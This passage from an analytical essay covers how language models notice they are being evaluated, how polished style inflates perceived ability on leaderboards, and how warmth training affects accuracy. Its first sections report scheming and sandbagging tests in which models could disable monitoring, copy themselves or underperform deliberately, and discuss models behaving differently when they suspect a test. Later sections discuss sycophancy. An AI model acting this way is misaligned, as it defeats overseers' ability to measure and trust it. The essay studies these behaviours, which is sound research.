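These predictions are tendencies, and a more flexible habit could pass some of the checks. If several demonstrations comment on sentences that don't belong, the model may learn to comment on any such sentence. That would be a real ability to detect oddity, but not to detect tests.

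A simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give a model 100 collections of documents in which the hidden sentence fits, 100 in which it doesn't, and 100 real web pages that naturally contain something out of place, such as a pizzeria's advertisement in the middle of an essay on startups. If the model mentioned a test in 2, 30 and 28 cases respectively, it would be treating mismatches as tests, even on ordinary web pages. If the counts were 2, 30 and 3, it would be distinguishing planted sentences from natural ones, which is much closer to what Albert claimed.

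Albert published one reply, with no count of how often Opus made such remarks and no comparison with other documents, which isn't enough for any of the five checks. Anthropic never published the demonstrations and rankings behind Claude 3, so outsiders can't search them for the remark.

### What later Claude models wrote during tests

A year later, researchers had begun to count such remarks. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) used tests of scheming, which give a model the opportunity to pursue a goal against the wishes of its developers or users. The model could run commands and read files, in which it found information about its own situation. In some scenarios it could then disable a monitoring system or copy itself to another server.

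Other scenarios tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model took a ten-question test in a subject such as biology and came across a document saying that the developers would make it unlearn its knowledge if it scored too well. A second model read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and extracted any passage showing that the first model believed it was being tested.

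Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to 33% of runs in one version of the sandbagging test. In one run, it described the purpose precisely, saying the "real test" was whether it would follow instructions accurately whatever the consequences. In the other scenarios, it often called the situation artificial but guessed the purpose wrongly. It thought the developers' memo was a test of whether it would stick to its assigned goal, and Apollo Research found no run in which it identified the subversive action being measured.

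These results fit a broad habit of suspecting artificial situations better than a phrase used only for misplaced sentences in documents. A model could have learned that habit from stories, AI safety research, or earlier training. Apollo Research also ran several models without a chain of thought on the subversion scenarios, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. Each mentioned a test in 1% of runs or fewer. Sonnet's parameters were the same in both modes, so its low rate is poor evidence that it couldn't recognise the test. Counting remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise one.

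Apollo Research also showed models transcripts of these tests and asked them to guess in one sentence why the conversation had taken place, without suggesting that it might be a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always recognised a test of its alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend. GPT-4.5 recognised many of the subversion transcripts but mistook the sandbagging ones for ordinary tests of knowledge, as their system message described them.

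The transcript's data format also mattered. GPT-4.5 was less likely to recognise the subversion tests when the transcript was in JSON than when it was in XML, while the reverse was true for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apollo Research called the measure noisy and the whole study less rigorous than a published paper.

Developers found the remarks harder to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test of whether it would flatter a user's political opinions, the model wrote "I think you're testing me" and asked for honesty about what was going on. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but Apollo Research also tested the model and couldn't rule out that its low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of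 the tests.

### Telling tests from real use

A model that suspects a test in every conversation would also recognise a strange scenario as a test, so measuring its ability to detect tests requires real conversations as well. Needham and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models to classify them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report the results of that study and try to correct two weaknesses in its design.

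The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one test transcript and one real conversation at random, it is the probability that the model gives the test the higher score for looking like a test, with ties counting as half:

> AUROC = P(score of test > score of real) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Guessing would score 0.5, and perfectly separating tests from real use would score 1. The best scores in Needham and colleagues' study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

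Li and colleagues used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Some questions were direct, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. Others were indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. They chose the best questions for each model separately, because questions chosen for one could work badly on another.

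Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are well above chance, and a general habit of suspecting tests can't explain them because it would raise the scores of tests and real conversations alike. If a test scores 0.6 and a real conversation 0.2, and a leading question raises both by 0.2, the test still scores higher and the AUROC doesn't change. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a leading question might raise some scores more than others, which could change the AUROC.

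But false alarms were common. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding conversations involving each of the six. A perfect detector would have scored every conversation 0. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, those with GPT models 0.53 and those with Gemini models 0.60. A model can therefore rank tests above real conversations fairly reliably and still mistake many real conversations for tests.

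The differences between those averages came mainly from how the models wrote, and less from what users asked them to do. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, because all the conversations were real. Claude's style apparently looked more like real use to every judge, including the GPT and Gemini models. Writing style can therefore distort a test of whether models recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with the model under test or closely related models.

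The wording of the question can also matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the purpose of transcripts from two benchmarks made of realistic work, it almost never judged that the purpose was to measure a model. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, over 89% of its answers pointed to a test. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a task that somebody needed done. But a researcher who asked only one of the questions would have reached the wrong conclusion about what the model could recognise.

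All of these figures come from asking the model directly, so they are better evidence of what it can recognise when prompted than of what it notices unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, provided the model answers honestly.

### Training without a reward for the remark

Fan's explanation depends on annotators, so a remark that spreads during training without any obvious influence from their taste is important evidence. OpenAI and Apollo Research investigated such a case in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The training was a capabilities-focused part of the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model o3, and it came before any safety or alignment training.

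The researchers gave successive checkpoints of the model the same alignment tests and counted how often its chain of thought mentioned being in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model's training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero throughout on difficult engineering tests, so the model had not just begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

OpenAI also counted a broader category that it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. For example, the reasoning might cover whether hidden tests will check the model's code. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it rose while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning can't be the whole cause.

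A comparison of two versions of a sandbagging test is stronger evidence against the idea that the model is repeating a stock phrase. In one version, the model was told that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other, it was told that scoring below the threshold would. The wording was almost identical, but mentions of the test rose significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. If words such as "evaluation" or "deployment" triggered the phrase, it should have become more common in both.

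One plausible cause is that thinking about the grader helps a model succeed. If a program checks the answers to a coding problem, a model that considers what the program might check will sometimes score higher, and reinforcement learning will make that kind of reasoning more frequent. The model may then reason the same way in alignment tests, even if no annotator liked its remarks about being tested.

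The growth in such remarks from 2% to 20.6% is good evidence that they can spread without annotators rewarding them. However, OpenAI doesn't say that human judgements played no part in the rewards, and the model was already making some of these remarks, so earlier training may have supplied the first examples. More importantly, the growth isn't evidence that the model became more perceptive. It did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it to classify transcripts. OpenAI suggests that the model became more inclined to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

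Some of the model's wording had become habitual. For whatever might be judging it, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which an annotator is unlikely to have written in that sense. It also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in five of the scenarios. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seemed to use its name for almost anything to do with safety or testing. METR, another organisation that tests models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to Redwood.

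### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

We can also test a remark by whether it changes what the model does. OpenAI reports that o3's statements about being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved, but the effect isn't always reassuring. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

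OpenAI is still trying to determine why the model improved in the log scenario. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may still think about oversight without writing those thoughts down. If developers train against the remark itself, they could get the second result and mistake it for the first.

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity to avoid relying on what it writes. They compare its activity on prompts that describe a test with its activity on similar prompts that describe real use, and extract the difference. They can then add or remove this pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite such experiments in the system cards, or release reports, that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In these experiments, changing the patterns associated with awareness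 of tests also changed behaviour relevant to safety. Other researchers found similar effects in open models.

This is stronger evidence than a remark, because the researchers intervened on the model and didn't use its wording in the measurement. But the pattern may not represent exactly what its label suggests, since prompts about tests may also differ from prompts about real use in how artificial or fictional they seem. OpenAI got mixed results when it tried the method on o3. In some tests, adding the pattern and subtracting it each removed the misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that the distinction between tests and real use was probably not the right concept for that model.

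### What this means for the 2024 remark

Fan may well have been right that Opus learned its line about paying attention from replies that annotators wrote or preferred. Later evidence does not rule this out. But recent models can distinguish tests from real conversations much better than chance, though they make many mistakes. This counts against the wider conclusion some readers drew from Fan's argument, that a model that appears to recognize a test is only ever repeating a phrase it learned.

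But Apollo Research, OpenAI and Li and colleagues tested later models, and we can infer little about Claude 3 Opus from those models' abilities. Later Claude models also made most of their remarks about being tested in a chain of thought, while Opus made its remark in a reply to the user. Apollo Research found that models without a chain of thought rarely mentioned being in a test, even in highly artificial scenarios, so Opus's remark was unusual. Its post-training may have encouraged personable asides, which would favour Fan's explanation. Or a sentence about figs and goat cheese among essays on startups may have been a very obvious clue that it was being tested.

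Opus could have noticed a real mismatch, recognised a common form of test and described it in words that an annotator would have liked. To find out how much each contributed, Anthropic would have to repeat the test many times with sentences that fit to varying degrees, compare checkpoints from before and after preference training, and retrain the model without similar remarks in its data.

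## When polished style is taken for ability

A model can seem perceptive when it remarks that it is being tested, and more ordinary habits, such as a confident tone and tidy lists, can make it seem knowledgeable. This misleads developers as well as users, because developers often compare models by asking people which replies they prefer.

### Models that copied ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its replies. The developers of one rival, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitation models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

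About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers write that the quality of the replies surprised them at first.

Results were very different on tests with right answers. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

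| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| A broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad collection made the models worse at recalling facts and didn't improve their scores on a general knowledge test or a coding test. Adding more conversations didn't help.

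The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time, so the imitation model was about as close as it could get. GPT-4 rated 98% of the imitation model's replies as authoritative in tone, the same share as for ChatGPT's.

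In one published example, ChatGPT and an imitation model are asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both replies open with an overview, list differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's is mostly correct, but the researchers call the imitation model's "completely inaccurate". A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge little besides the layout and tone. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers'. The researchers had also left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, though running the code would have exposed many mistakes.

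The crowd workers were partly right, though. The imitation models followed instructions far better than the models they started from and produced less toxic text, and a reply that stays on the subject has some value even when it contains errors.

The paper's general pessimism about imitation has held up less well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes small Qwen and Llama models that became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning on that model's output, including long worked solutions. A worked solution shows the intermediate steps, so a model that learns to predict it gets practice in the method, whereas many of ChatGPT's replies in 2023 gave little more than a conclusion. Developers can also discard solutions with wrong answers.

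This fits one of Gudibande and colleagues' results better than it fits their title. Training LLaMA 13B on the 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two-thirds of its gap with ChatGPT on Natural Questions. Imitation can apparently transfer a skill if the training data exercises that skill and the base model is good enough. The study still shows that the judges could not tell a model that had gained the skill from one that had gained only the style.

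### How Chatbot Arena separates style from strength

The same weakness affects public leaderboards that rank models by vote. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do with rankings, so length and lists can raise a model's score too.

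ChatBotArena's scores drew complaints in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did better than many people thought it deserved. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it probably benefited from its distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks. It probably also benefited from something other than style, because Claude refused slightly too many requests.

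LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the leaderboard, describes an attempt to measure how much style contributed. Each model m has a strength β in the ordinary formula. The new version adds four terms for the style of the two replies:

> log odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values compare the replies' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. For a feature f, the comparison is

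> z = normalised value of (f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B))

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens is about 2% of the combined length for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for replies of 20 and 40 tokens.

The regression can separate style from strength because a model facing the same opponent sometimes writes the longer reply and sometimes the shorter one. If it wins more often when its reply is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length and the rest to β, the model's strength.

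| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length clearly mattered most. Without length in the regression, lists seem more than three times as important, presumably because replies with lists tend to be longer.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their contests, and A's replies are always longer by one standard deviation, taken here as the unit of z. The log odds of 60% are 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, more than half of A's apparent lead. The remaining 0.156 means that A would win about 54% of the time if the replies were equally long.

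Some of the real rankings changed a lot. The table gives places before and after the adjustment for all four features, first for all prompts and then for a set of hard ones.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
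| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, which supports the complaints about GPT-4o-mini. But the leading model stayed first, so style was not the main reason for its rank. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own figures the model stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

### What the adjustment may take away

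A serious objection to treating the adjusted ranking as the true one is that clear structure and a fitting tone are part of a good answer. Someone resetting a router is better served by numbered steps than by a paragraph, and an explanation of a proof may need to be long. If longer replies win partly because they explain more, the regression counts some of that explanation as style, and the model gets no credit for it.

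LMSYS concedes this point, noting that its analysis is observational and that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make a reply both longer and better. In the example of models A and B, if half of the effect of length came from useful content, A should keep half of the 0.249, and its fair win rate would be about 57% instead of 54%. We can't determine from the votes alone which figure is right.

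LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which would help researchers measure how votes change when people see the same content with and without a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something close to this with their rewritten answers, and people mostly preferred the structured version. But even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much people like lists. To find out whether a list makes an answer more useful, researchers would have to check whether readers find the information faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

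Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily conversation may want the unadjusted scores, since they will read the style along with the substance. A programmer whose software extracts a single number from each reply has no use for headings and may want the adjusted scores. Neither ranking measures correctness, because visitors can vote for a wrong answer even when it is written in plain prose.

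The leaderboard, now called Arena, has kept the method. In October 2026 its site still carries the same explanation, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, with the same four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also on the site, notes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than older ones. It extends the method to tone by adding the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Sentiment control* announces a plan to offer this adjustment in every category but warns that a positive tone and a good answer may naturally go together. So Arena adjusts scores for style afterwards, and the objection about longer replies applies equally to friendlier ones.

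### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

A leaderboard that rewards style gives developers a reason to tune models for style. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, then called LMArena. That version was a different model from the one Meta released.

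LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, with prompts, replies and votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies to prevent the same confusion in future. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies in the published contests.

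According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told the news site The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online calls the answer somewhat evasive, but notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". However, Meta failed to say that the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

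The difference was large. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post from 11 April that put the released version in 32nd place. The released version looked respectable on measures that don't depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the organisation was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that changes aimed at voters made a decent model rank very high on one leaderboard.

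It is harder to say how many of those changes were stylistic. Meta has said only that the experimental version was tuned for conversation, which could include better handling of what users want as well as emojis and headings. A fair test would compare both versions using the style-controlled regression and measure how much of the gap remained.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his claim that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was in a position to know, but his account shouldn't be treated as neutral because he was leaving on bad terms to start his own company.

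### What style does to a judge

The crowd workers in 2023 and the leaderboard's voters might have done better with more expertise or more time. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by comparing how crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A short answer can look careless even when it is correct, but readers have to check a false statement to notice the error.

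Length also affects trust when people see only one answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people had more confidence in a model's answer when it came with a longer explanation, even though the extra length didn't make the answer more likely to be right. This concerns users more than annotators, because a user reads one answer and has to decide whether to act on it.

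Training could make the problem worse if it rewards whatever persuades the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading and programming problems, and reported that people accepted wrong answers more often after the model had undergone RLHF. But researchers who later reviewed the experiment's code reported bugs that made the training unrealistic, and they could not reproduce the effect in the part they corrected. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive their judges.

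People may also trust a model more because it takes their side. Wu and colleagues summarise a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants, some of whom received validating advice about a personal conflict. The advice made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. If they had rated those conversations, they would have favoured the advice that served them worse. However, the same review cites an experiment on tone in which readers often preferred less human-like replies.

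### Training a model to sound warmer

The discussion so far has covered how style can hide or exaggerate a model's ability. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer can change a model's style without changing anything else.

Researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 ShareGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original on four sets of questions.

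| Test | Increase in wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (MASK Disinformation) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. It rose to 11.9 when the user's message also expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. In an example published by the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that they think he did. The original model answers no and gives the date of Hitler's death. The warm model replies with an invitation to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and the claim that many people believe he escaped.

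The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for any task, so the averages are safer to quote.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but an increase of 7 points remained after allowing for length. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in Llama 8B's knowledge score, so general damage seems unlikely in the larger models. Most importantly, when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, they made about as many mistakes as the original models, or fewer.

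Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study lacked a neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained three smaller models on a neutral and a warm version. The table shows how the models' scores changed, in percentage points, on the benchmarks that both studies used.

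| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral / warm | Qwen3 8B, neutral / warm | DeepSeek-R1, neutral / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MASK | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |

Neutral training did about as much harm as warm training. Warm training lowered scores by over a point more than neutral training only for Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA. Scores on MASK, which has just 125 questions here, vary widely, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single cell.

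Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Gudibande and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2023, when they also trained models on ShareGPT and factual recall fell, even though the models weren't being trained to be warm. Many of the replies in ShareGPT come from an older version of ChatGPT, so a more capable model trained on them may learn to answer like that older version.

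But this doesn't refute the first study, because its cold models learned from the same conversations and lost almost no accuracy. Model size could explain the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues trained much smaller models, which may lose more from any fine-tuning. The teams also scored answers differently. Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text replies, while Shi and colleagues often used multiple choice or exact matches, where a change of format alone can lower the score. Running the neutral control on the larger models would do much to settle the disagreement.

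Other experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth matters more than their paper's title implies. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%, a drop that training data can't explain. The same prompt halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions encouraged the model to work through the problems. When they fine-tuned three models on examples closer to the tests, uniformly warm replies lowered the MASK honesty scores of all three by 9 to 23 points.

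They also tried matching the tone to the task, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for users who were wrong, and warm ones for people who wanted emotional support. This did better on MASK than uniform warmth with every model. It also made Llama less sycophantic, though from a very poor starting point. The share of replies that resisted the user's view rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. Llama's coding score fell by 11 points in the same run.

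*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest decline in general knowledge. How much accuracy a model loses when it learns a friendly manner therefore seems to depend on the examples used to teach it. A demonstration that kindly corrects a sad user's mistake would teach something different from one that comforts the user without correcting it.

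## How developers find and remove a habit

The two teams that trained warmer models disagreed about what caused the extra errors, partly because neither ran all the controls needed to find the cause. A developer who wants to remove a habit also has to find its cause, which could be the demonstrations, the rankings, the reward model or the system prompt, but unlike outsiders, the developer can inspect all four.

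In a thorough audit, the developer first defines the habit so that a program can count it, then compares how often it appears across checkpoints and in preferred and rejected replies. Next, the developer tests the reward model on pairs of replies that differ only in the habit. Finally, the developer changes one possible source of the habit and measures again.

### Following one phrase through training

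Suppose users complain that a model keeps writing "I hear you". The developer writes a program that checks whether each reply contains the phrase, then reads some of the matches to exclude sentences such as "I hear you're moving to Leeds". Longer replies are more likely to contain any given phrase, so it helps to compare passages of equal length, as Juzek and colleagues did.

The developer then gives the same prompts to every checkpoint.

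| Model | Replies with "I hear you" |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% |
| After SFT | 5% |
| After preference training | 40% |
| Released product, with its system prompt | 10% |

Most of the increase came during preference training. The system prompt then hid much of it, so someone who tested only the released product would think the habit was fairly mild.

The next step is to check the rankings, where the phrase appears in 12% of preferred replies and 8% of rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs, that is 1,200 preferred replies and 800 rejected ones. If both replies contain the phrase in 200 pairs, those pairs can't be used to tell whether annotators liked it. That leaves 1,000 pairs in which only the preferred reply had the phrase and 600 in which only the rejected reply did. Annotators preferred the reply with the phrase in 62.5% of these 1,600 pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(1,000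 / 600), or 0.51. With β at 0.25, that gap would raise the phrase's share from 5% to 29%.

The model came to use the phrase in 40% of its replies, so the reward model may reward the phrase more than annotators did. To check, the developer writes 500 replies in two versions, with and without the phrase, and scores them all with the reward model. The version with the phrase scores 0.8 higher on average, enough to raise the phrase's share to 56% if training reached its optimum. But people shown the same pairs choose the version with the phrase only half the time. In the original rankings, annotators were probably rewarding something that often came with the phrase, such as close attention to the user's problem.

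These comparisons still don't prove what caused the habit, so the developer retrains the model with one source changed at a time.

| Change | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| No demonstrations contain the phrase | 0.5% | 6% |
| The reward model no longer favours the phrase | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Correcting the reward model or cleaning the demonstrations removes most of the habit. Cleaning the demonstrations works almost as well, even though SFT added only a few percentage points, because preference training multiplies the habit's initial odds. A developer would therefore be wrong to look for a single cause, or to fix only the stage where the rate rose most. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may test these changes on a smaller one, though the result might not carry over.

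### What Meta tracked in its social chat models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine version of this audit at Meta. Starting from Llama 3.1, the company built 15 successive versions of a chat model for AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the product more, so its idea of a good reply differs from what a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would want.

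Meta's team defines an artifact feature as any function of the conversation and the reply that returns a yes-or-no answer or a number. For example, one feature checks whether the reply contains a phrase like "I feel like", and another counts its emojis. The team also tracks length and formatting, and updates the list of features as the model changes.

It compares these features in preferred and rejected replies, and in the model's outputs after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It also compares the replies that the reward model selects as new demonstrations with those it rejects, which could catch a loop like the one that spread goblin references through OpenAI's models. Because ordinary rankings miss patterns repeated across many replies, annotators also answer a standing question about whether a reply is "templated", meaning that it repeats such a pattern.

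List use changed little over the 15 versions, but emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12. In response, Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell in versions 13 to 15. Even so, the share of replies with emojis was more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1.

Nie and colleagues say that a drop in engagement helped reveal the problem. In a week-long trial, version 12 lowered engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, by 2.9%. But version 11, also part of the emoji spike, had raised it by 18.2%. Meta mainly blames version 12's failure on training that optimized too heavily for an unreliable reward model's scores, so the emojis may have been a symptom. Engagement alone would have been a poor guide to whether the model used too many emojis. Meta published its emoji counts by version, so outsiders can't tell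 which training stage added the emojis.

In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. That is plausible, but the reward model could still have given higher scores to an excited tone that usually comes with emojis. Removing emojis from the earlier turns during training as well would help distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment shows that hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop it from spreading.

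### Finding preferences that nobody has named

These audits start with a feature that someone has thought to count. OpenAI counted goblins because a researcher happened to notice a few. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds features in preference data without a predefined list.

The method first turns each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. To label a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis", which a smaller model checks on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for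 length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On Arena's data, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's win rate by 19 percentage points. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness rankings. A developer who mixes such datasets could train a model on a combination of preferences that no group of raters holds.

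The method also finds patterns that a reward model might apply too widely. In one dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant, such as in replies about solar panels.

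The features capture only about two-thirds of what a trained reward model can predict beyond chance. With 32 features per dataset, the method would probably describe mentions of goblins as part of a playful tone, if it found them at all. It also can't detect a preference for something that never varies. If both replies in every pair open with "Great question!", the rankings contain no evidence about that opening, though the model may still learn it from the demonstrations.

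### What the remedies change

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting guidelines | Future demonstrations and rankings | New annotation, while old data keeps the habit |
| Filtering or balancing data | What the model or reward model learns from | Loss of legitimate uses |
| Counterfactual pairs | The reward model's response to one feature | Overcorrection |
| Length-adjusted rewards | The score during reinforcement learning | Growth of another habit |
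| Blocking phrases | The words available while the model writes | Slower replies |
| System-prompt instructions | The text the model reads first | The habit stays in the parameters |

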